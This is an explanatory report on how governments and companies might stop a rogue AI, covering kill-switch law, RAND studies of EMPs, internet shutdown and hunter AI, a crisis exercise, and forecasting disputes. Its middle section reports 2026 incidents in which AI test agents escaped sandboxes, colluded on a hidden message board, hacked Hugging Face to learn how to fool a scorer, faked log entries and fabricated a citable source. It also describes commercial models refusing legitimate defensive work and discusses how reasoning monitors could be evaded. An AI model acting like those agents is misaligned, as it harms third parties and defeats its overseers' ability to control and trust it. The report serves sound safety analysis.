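If the company refused to act, the government would have to step in. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, which is the case where cutting the electricity makes most sense. It finds that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally do this quickly. Realistically, they would have to go through the courts. In an obvious emergency, officials might act first and argue about the law later, but cutting the grid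 connection still might not work. In two recent cases, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on on-site backup power.

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026 that would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that might cause catastrophic damage. According to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), it would also let the Department of Homeland Security shut systems off, but the bill had stalled by September. That month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered an expert panel to study a kill switch, nearly two years after vetoing a bill that would have required one. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

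One proposal could work beyond a single company. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, suggested AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop whatever was running on them. Countries with advanced chips would have to agree to build this mechanism into all of them well before an emergency, since chips without it would keep working.

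### Vermeer's last resorts

Michael Vermeer, who proposed RAND's study of extinction, has examined the second situation. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solve. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what would have to be true for each of three such options to succeed.

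He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that officials have judged it an imminent and catastrophic threat. He also assumes that the AI could survive without human maintainers, which Timothy Lee doesn't expect for decades. He considers only measures that could have a worldwide effect and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

### Electromagnetic pulses

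A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. The pulse would be meant to destroy the electronics that the AI runs on, or at least the power lines that supply them. At its strongest, it could put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, enough to ruin small components. But buildings weaken the pulse. A building with metal siding and no windows would cut the field to a tenth, leaving about 50 volts across the same antenna.

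The pulse is also near full strength only over a limited area. Vermeer estimates that a single explosion would produce more than 75% of the maximum over about 100,000 square kilometres. He then works through what he calls an extreme example, in which the United States has to cover a tenth of the world's land:

- The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land.
- A tenth of that is 15 million square kilometres.
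- At 100,000 square kilometres each, covering it takes 15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

Covering all the land would take about 1,500 explosions. They couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long.

Vermeer thinks the plan makes sense only under four assumptions:

1. The pulses damage enough of the equipment that the AI needs. Nobody can find this out without setting one off.
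2. The United States has enough suitable warheads and can deliver them.
3. The pulses harm the AI more than they harm people's ability to fight it.
4. Other nuclear powers don't retaliate, although the attack would look exactly like a first strike.

The collateral damage would be enormous. In the example, pulses would hit an area nearly twice the size of the contiguous United States, and power, telecommunications and computing could fail across much of it. People would then lose the equipment they needed to respond to whatever the AI did next.

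If officials knew where the AI was, they would need fewer explosions to create the pulses, but as Vermeer points out, they could then cut the power to those places instead. Without that knowledge, they would need far more explosions, and most would damage places with no copy of the AI.

### Shutting down the internet

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself to more computers and to keep existing copies from working together. People would still have to find and delete those copies, and to organise this without the internet.

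Vermeer considers interfering with the system that directs traffic between networks, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and the physical connections. Each option would require the United States to gain control of many organisations at almost the same time. Most of the companies that run the internet's backbone are probably based abroad. The naming system looks easier to control, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in friendly countries. Even then, most name lookups would probably keep working for about a day.

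The physical network would be the hardest part to shut down. It includes more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest would slow traffic a great deal, but Vermeer thinks disconnecting everything in time would be physically impossible. Jason Rebholz, who runs a security company, said in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that a universal switch for AI was "near impossible" today and compared it to shutting down the whole internet.

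The plan also assumes that losing these systems would stop the AI as well as the people who use them. Vermeer thinks this may be unrealistic, because engineers designed website names for human convenience. The harm to people is much more certain, since banks, traffic control, emergency services, armed forces and the control systems of power and water companies all use the internet. The damage would grow each day the shutdown lasted.

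### Specialised AI against the rogue AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one, and he describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Both would have to be very good at breaking into computers. The vermin would also have to change themselves fast enough to compete with the rogue AI. They would take processing power from everybody else too. Vermeer says they would ideally have a built-in way to be stopped afterwards.

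The hunter AI would have to be powerful enough to beat the rogue AI while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects that no system could do both. Tight restrictions might cause the hunter to lose, but without them it might become a second rogue AI. Its owners could give it a big advantage by running it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could take.

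He thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two measures, but calls it highly speculative. It would also require developers to have made a very capable AI that reliably does what they want. Developers who could do that would already have solved much of the problem that produced the rogue AI, though a less careful developer might have built the rogue AI.

Vermeer suggests using the measures together, beginning with specialised AI, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulses as a last resort. The order matters because the specialised AI needs working computers and connections, which the other two measures would take away.

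### What his conclusion leaves open

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable or effective, so preventing such a crisis is very important. But he considered only worldwide measures that one country could take alone. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres or isolating parts of a network, as well as attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He also left out military strikes and microwave weapons because they would be hard to use globally. He thinks the options he left out are probably critical to any overall strategy.

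So his paper is good evidence that the United States has no worldwide off switch, but much weaker evidence that many countries acting together couldn't stop a rogue AI. He recommends that they plan for this. If every country had a plan for the data centres on its own territory, nobody would need to pulse a tenth of the world's land.

The countries would have to act repeatedly, though. Suppose a joint shutdown removed 98% of the copies and the rest doubled every week. There would be as many copies as before in less than six weeks. The shutdown would be valuable if people used that time to fix the computers the AI had been running on, but not if they assumed they had succeeded and switched everything back on.

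A country that refused to take part in emergency measures would be a serious problem. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor its main rival could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The essay is about deterring a rival's AI project, but the same limit would apply to destroying copies of a rogue AI in the rival's territory. Stopping those copies would depend on persuading the rival's government to do it.

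### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Governments can't cooperate against a rogue AI until they know they are facing one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that working this out was the main difficulty in Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, seven of them very senior. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

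Participants played the president's top national security advisers for two hours. They first heard that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that there were reports of similar attacks around the world. They had to recommend a response, although nobody knew who was responsible. The story then jumped ahead a week, and they had to advise the president again after learning that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

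In the first half, the advice depended on whom the participants suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response they favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

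The president couldn't easily prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation. Suppose the advisers think there is a 50% chance that China is responsible, a 30% chance that terrorists are and a 20% chance that a rogue AI is. If they act on the most likely explanation, there is a 50% chance that they are wrong, and they may then have made an enemy of the country whose help they need. But waiting for better evidence would give a rogue AI longer to spread.

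Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was attacking. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that the attackers might have got into, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a faster way to identify an attacker and a private channel to China that the two governments had set up before any crisis.

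Once they knew about the rogue AI, the participants wanted to attack it but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulses. In two of the runs they also discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others worried that vigilantes would wreck equipment people needed.

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. RAND's researchers wrote the AI's spread into the story, so the exercise isn't evidence that an AI could spread so far. It is better evidence about governments, since it suggests that experienced people would disagree about what was happening when quick action mattered most, and that they don't think the United States has a plan.

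### Defences that don't need an off switch

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that a catastrophe would follow. If power stations, weapons and laboratories were secure enough, a rogue AI on thousands of computers might do only some damage before people removed it over months. This objection depends on people protecting the things an AI could use to kill, recovering quickly from the attacks that succeed, and giving defenders AI as good as the attacker's.

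Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue for the first part in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. They propose building security on mathematical and physical limits, which no amount of intelligence removes. One of their examples is the one-time pad, a code that combines a message with a random key that is just as long and is never used again. Without the key, an intercepted six-letter message could just as well mean "attack" as "defend". The coded text alone contains no information about the content, so even a superintelligence could learn nothing about the content from it.

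People who hold keys or passwords are less predictable than mathematics, so Vermeer and Heitzenrater would require several of them to approve anything dangerous. If an AI needed to persuade three people and had a 10% chance with each, its chance of persuading all three would be 0.1%, provided they decided independently. At least one of them would almost certainly refuse, and could then raise the alarm. The AI's chance of success would be higher if the three thought alike or trusted the same false information. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to notice, but they don't promise perfect security.

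The history of cyberattacks gives sceptics some support. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategists' expectations. Sulmeyer also expects AI to change the conditions that have limited these operations, so past failures are only a rough guide. Rebholz told IT Brew that existing defences still work against AI, although attacks will come faster. He sells such defences, but his claim is plausible for today's systems.

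The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* replies to Vermeer and Heitzenrater's work. It agrees that protecting possible targets is worth attempting, partly because this would help against every dangerous AI, including an obedient one used by a terrorist or a hostile state. It also supports requiring several people's approval. But it objects that human attackers have already beaten several of the safeguards the RAND researchers recommend, and that improving them could take years, which people might not have if AI advances quickly.

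The essay also warns that a great many things would need protecting. In its example, an AI kills 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, to frighten everyone else into submission. To prevent that, people would have to secure nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, power plants and self-driving cars. If there were 10,000 such targets and each had a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, ten would fail on average, and the chance that none failed would be less than one in 20,000.

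But ten failures aren't necessarily a catastrophe. Few people might die if all ten were water companies that could go back to manual control within a day, but millions might if one was a store of smallpox. So defenders need exceptional security around the few things that could kill millions on their own, and quick recovery for the rest. The participants in RAND's exercise wanted much the same when they asked for backup systems for food, finance and health care.

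Defenders with comparable AI are harder to count on. The essay *Option control* examines the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. If it is right, secure buildings and ordinary software wouldn't be enough to protect people, and they would also need a superintelligent agent they could trust. Vermeer found the same difficulty with hunter/killer AI. Against systems that aren't far above human level, defenders could use narrower tools and would have more time to check them.

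*Hardening against AI takeover* also doubts that governments will prepare, since many decision-makers don't take the danger seriously. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives them a self-interested reason to do so. He expects damaging AI incidents to become common, most of them far smaller than a catastrophe, and argues that countries should care about what they gain from AI minus the damage. For example, a country that gains $1 trillion a year from AI and loses $400 billion to accidents does worse than one that gains $800 billion and loses $100 billion. If he is right, governments and companies will have good reasons to invest in recovery even if they don't believe in rogue AI. But preparing for common accidents may do little against an attacker that hits everything at once.

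Resilience can also make an AI harder to switch off. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States' AI industry more resilient, mainly so that rival countries gain less by attacking it. A data centre that keeps running after an enemy cuts its power will also keep running after its own government does. Making hospitals and water supplies able to work without AI would help the sceptics' case more than making AI impossible to turn off.

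## What AI agents did on real systems without permission in 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that AI agents had broken into the company's systems and carried out the whole attack by themselves. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, didn't know whose agents they were. The advisers in RAND's exercise had the same problem on a much larger scale, because they couldn't tell whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was attacking them.

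OpenAI did not know at first that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were its own. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says the attack would have caused an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company.

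The attack was far from catastrophic, but it is some of the best evidence on whether people notice a misbehaving AI and stop it in time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a target program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of the protections that its customers' models have, to find out the most these models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and stay off the internet, but the safeguards meant to enforce this failed.

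METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and a colleague spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, but more than 90% of the 533 already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined.

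Most of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

The agents cooperated much as Karnofsky assumed AI copies would. One sent hundreds of assignments, and others knowingly ruined their own chances on the test to get information for the group. They also interfered with one another, and some refused to help. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and stayed out of it. A few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But the alert that led OpenAI to its agents came from monitoring software, not from an agent that objected. So a conspiracy of AIs might stay secret even after one member disapproves of it.

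### What the agents wanted

The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task rarely gave up, and many began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI says the agents were searching for solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them, so they looked for information that would help them get past that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

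Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. This makes them misaligned, but their goal was modest. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

METR's conclusion about the motive is plausible but not certain. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI to read them, and they say this AI was often unreliable. They also couldn't question the main model. But the agents stated their aims openly and repeatedly, and OpenAI's account differs only on whether the agents were looking for answers or for information about the scorer.

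### How long people took to notice

OpenAI had several chances to catch the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The table uses dates from OpenAI's technical report and counts the days until 20 July, when the company linked its agents to the attack.

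| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | About 55 |
| 27 June | Monitoring software raises an alert, but staff decide that the test can continue | 23 |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and they shut it down | 15 |
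| 7 July | The hacking tests resume | 13 |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet | 12 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 4 |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to stop the test | 1 |

The early failures were mostly organisational. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the alert on 5 July didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, although another team had seen an agent using one in May. A company can fix this more easily than it can build a detector for a new kind of behaviour. But large organisations in many fields have trouble passing on warnings, and that would help a rogue AI.

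The final alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, but staff didn't begin stopping the test until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents gained further access to OpenAI's research systems. The company's new rule for severe alerts would cut that delay to 30 minutes.

Hugging Face responded much faster. The agents got in on a Saturday, and the company cut them off on the Monday. An AI system that sorts the company's security alerts had flagged the break-in. Staff then used other AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but these blocked the requests because their safety filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face used a freely available model on its own computers. This supports the sceptics' expectation that defenders will have useful AI too, provided that it doesn't block their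 requests.

But two days was a long time for these agents, which took less than 13 hours to get from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI thinks it could have caught the agents earlier. It already had AI monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, so it may be too favourable. The attack would also have been easy for the monitors to detect, because the agents wrote down what they were doing.

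METR found that agents had faked record entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all from small tests. In the cases it saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and they made little effort to hide their reasoning. Monitors that read this reasoning might do much worse against an AI that was trying to hide from them.

### How much harm they did

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. They also got passwords and keys for its cloud accounts and internal messaging system. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had changed the public models and datasets on its site. According to the company's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security, the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected.

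Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace its passwords and keys. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. After learning who was responsible, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The harm was small compared with the access the agents had gained. They could probably have deleted data or disrupted the service. But even destroying everything on Hugging Face's servers would fall far short of a catastrophe, because those servers don't control a power grid or a laboratory.

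### Other incidents

Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор* mentions that an OpenAI agent reportedly accessed non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, on 18 June. The Australian government did not receive a report of it until 10 September, 84 days later. It is unclear how much of that time passed before anyone noticed the access and how much passed afterwards. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation into whether the incident had affected other government systems.

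Anthropic had a similar problem. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by an employee of a security company, says that Claude models reached the internet three times during hacking tests and got into real organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July and that the tests dated back to April. The public therefore learned of the earliest incident at least three months after it happened. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

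TechRadar adds that in some of these incidents, the developers had told the models they were in a simulation. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated has made a mistake, so its attack is weaker evidence of bad goals than the behavior of OpenAI's agents. It is just as good evidence about detection, since people have to notice the attack whatever the model's reason for it.

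The UK AI Security Institute's case is more encouraging. During its 122 test runs, a human maintainer, someone who decides which changes to accept into a piece of software, rejected malicious code. This shows that ordinary review can stop an AI, but it would be less reliable against many attempts. If reviewers caught 95% of malicious changes and an AI submitted 50 of them to different projects, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one got through. However, reviewers on an average of 47 or 48 projects would have evidence of what the AI was doing, so it might not have long to exploit any changes that got through.

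In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company hadn't disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). These were its first reports under a new disclosure framework. In one example from Denar.mk, an agent that couldn't find a source for its answer put a file online so that it could cite it as evidence.

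Nobody can tell from the known cases how many others there have been. Ten known cases would imply about 12 in total if companies find and disclose 80% of such incidents, but about 50 if they find and disclose only 20%. The hidden cases are also likely to be the ones in which detection worked worst.

### What sceptics and proponents can claim

Sceptics can point out that hundreds of capable agents attacked Hugging Face, but the company removed them within days and nobody was hurt. The models were running on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could shut them down without any of the worldwide measures that Vermeer studied. Hugging Face's quick response also suggests that possible targets can protect themselves even when a developer has lost track of its AI.

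Saying that the attack was "found and stopped" slightly overstates the response, though. METR reports that a large share of the agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified, but it doesn't know why. The attack faded before Hugging Face cut off access, partly because these runs had ended. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down the whole family of models behind the attack, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July, ten days after the final alert.

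Proponents can answer that detection was slow even though the agents were easy to notice. On 4 July, the agents were so active that they knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. They weren't trying to cause mass harm, and they mostly didn't try to hide from people. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) concludes that everyone responsible for advanced AI, including governments and the AI companies, is completely unprepared.

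The limited harm is very weak evidence of how much harm these agents could have done. Even if they had been capable of killing a million people, they would still have spent the weekend looking for information about the scorer, because that was what they wanted. Agents incapable of killing anyone would have done the same. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

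The slow detection is more informative, but it mainly shows how OpenAI monitored its tests in mid-2026. It is a poor guide to how quickly people would find a hostile AI. Such an AI would try to hide, and it might be much better at hiding. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who used to lead a team at Anthropic, thinks AI models could become significantly better at concealing what they do within six to twelve months, according to Denar.mk. But mass harm would usually take longer than a weekend and would involve laboratories, factories or weapons, so people would have more chances to notice it.

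If a hostile AI needed a year of secret work and people had a 5% chance of discovering it each day, they would almost certainly catch it before it finished. If it hid so well that the daily chance was only 0.1%, it would have about a 69% chance of going unnoticed for the whole year. With a 5% daily chance, OpenAI's agents would still have had about a 57% chance of going unnoticed for the eleven days between regaining internet access and the final alert. So the fact that they went unnoticed is compatible with a daily chance of detection that would almost certainly stop a year-long plan. The July attack doesn't show what the daily chance would be for an AI that is trying to hide from people.

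The incidents do disprove the narrower claims that AI agents can't find new security flaws, coordinate in their hundreds or attack a company for days without human direction. They don't show that an AI could overcome a physical bottleneck, because the agents acted only on computers.

### Pausing as a countermeasure

OpenAI responded to the attack partly by slowing down. It stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it tested its security and moved staff to safety work. OpenAI says this came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

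This is evidence that a leading company will give up some progress after a warning, unlike the fictional company in AI 2027's race ending. But a short pause doesn't slow progress much. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, two weeks without any progress would leave it only about 8% shorter than it would have been. So a pause is useful mainly for what the company fixes during it. OpenAI now requires its monitors to read the reasoning of its more capable models whenever those models use tools in this kind of training or in tests.

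The protections OpenAI gives customers might greatly reduce the number of agents that misbehave. OpenAI found that these protections can make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the hacking test. A hundredfold reduction would cut 700 attackers to seven. Seven agents might never have formed a group, but even a few could be dangerous, since a single agent started the main message board and a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face.

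A pause by one company also doesn't stop its competitors. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download and run, to reach similar abilities soon. OpenAI had a reason to pause because its agents attacked another company for the sake of a test score. The AI in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario behaves well until it can win, so its developers would have much less reason to pause.

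## Forecasters' attempt to find evidence that would settle the dispute

Sceptics and proponents can both find support in the July attack. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, has made the most systematic attempt to find out what evidence would change their minds. In 2022 it held a tournament that measured the disagreement about AI and other dangers. In 2023 it brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views for two months to work out why they disagreed.

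### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. The table shows their median forecasts for AI.

| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
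|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was the death of ten per cent of humanity, or about 800 million people, so a disaster that killed 50 million wouldn't count.

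The sceptics doubted extinction mainly because killing nearly everyone would be difficult. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to groups with no outside contact. RAND later examined the same argument about dispersed populations. Another team argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons, because neither could threaten it. Sceptics also expected armies to fight back and doubted that anyone would let an AI control nuclear weapons.

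The raccoon argument applies only to an AI that kills people to remove a threat. Some forecasters replied that an AI might kill everyone as a side effect, for example by lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

Remote villages also can't explain most of the difference between the groups. The superforecasters thought extinction was about one-sixth as likely as the 10% catastrophe, and the experts thought it was one-fourth as likely. Remote villages do nothing to prevent the catastrophe, yet the superforecasters gave it only a 2.13% chance, so they must have been relying mostly on other reasons.

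Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, but that group had only five members. The superforecasters outperformed the experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them had discussed forecasts together before. Skill at this task is therefore weak evidence that the lower estimates are right.

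*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the two groups hardly converged during the tournament, although the institute had paid people for persuading others (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments for worrying about AI.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned forecasters

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested that suspicion in the institute's second project, which they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine of them superforecasters) who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and given good reasons. For the concerned group, they chose 11 AI safety researchers and generalists whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started that search with recommendations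 from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

The participants worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read Karnofsky's essays and questioned AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the minds of people on one or both sides.

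The forecasters were predicting existential catastrophe, which the study defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is much narrower than Carlsmith's because it excludes an AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive in a rich economy.

| Median forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
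|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap closed by about five percentage points, or a fifth, but mostly for reasons other than the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another had shifted some probability from the study's kind of catastrophe to an AI takeover, which doesn't suggest less concern about AI.

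Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the two groups' remaining disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked them for the best arguments on each side, they gave similar lists, both of which included the difficulty of killing everyone. But someone can summarise an argument without fully appreciating it, and the researchers accept that deeper understanding might take longer.

They also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1%, about eight times the group's figure for existential catastrophe, so the survival of remote communities did affect their forecasts. But the median concerned participant said 32%, so the two groups disagreed strongly even about an outcome that didn't depend on whether those communities survived.

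### Calculating the value of a crux

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on 33 that would resolve by 2030. A good crux must make a big difference to people's forecasts and have a reasonable chance of happening. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculated two scores. "Value of information" measures how much a person should expect the answer to change their own forecast. "Value of discrimination" measures how much the answer should be expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts.

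Their main example is whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can plan how to replicate by themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The table gives two participants' answers under the names the study assigned them.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
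| Chance that the evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Participants gave the first three numbers, and the researchers worked out the last. Yael's current forecast has to be the weighted average of the two conditional ones, so the last number is (22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) ÷ 0.685 = 19.4%.
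2. The researchers combined the two people's chances for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460, so the combined odds are √(0.176 × 0.460) = 0.285, which is a probability of 22.2%.
3. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points.

So learning the answer should bring Blake and Yael about one point closer together. The study's official score, which uses a logarithmic measure of disagreement, is slightly higher, at 5.35% of the gap or about 1.2 points.

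Even this small convergence depends on Yael having overestimated the chance of the crux. If we used Yael's own 31.5% in step 3, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points, because Yael's current forecast already accounts for both outcomes. The gap shrinks only if the evaluators don't find these abilities and Yael's forecast falls. If they do find them, Blake's forecast barely changes and the gap grows to 30 points.

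This was still the best crux in the study. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The runner-up, a question about AI writing AI, was best for only seven.

### Cruxes that matter to only one side

Each group would learn most if people it already trusts changed their minds. For the sceptics, the best crux was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The answers would give the two groups 1.15% and 2.43%, respectively, of the information they would get from an oracle that told them whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe. The sceptics cared so little about the alignment researchers' views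 that the answer to the second question would probably widen the disagreement.

The sceptics' second-best crux is the closest to the objection about physical limits. The crux is whether a panel of top superforecasters in 2030 will think it more than 90% likely that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100. The median sceptic's forecast would be 0.75% if the panel did think so and 0.19% if it didn't. The median concerned participant's forecast would stay at 25% either way. Most of the concerned group seem to have already assumed that a sufficiently capable AI would find a way to cause extinction.

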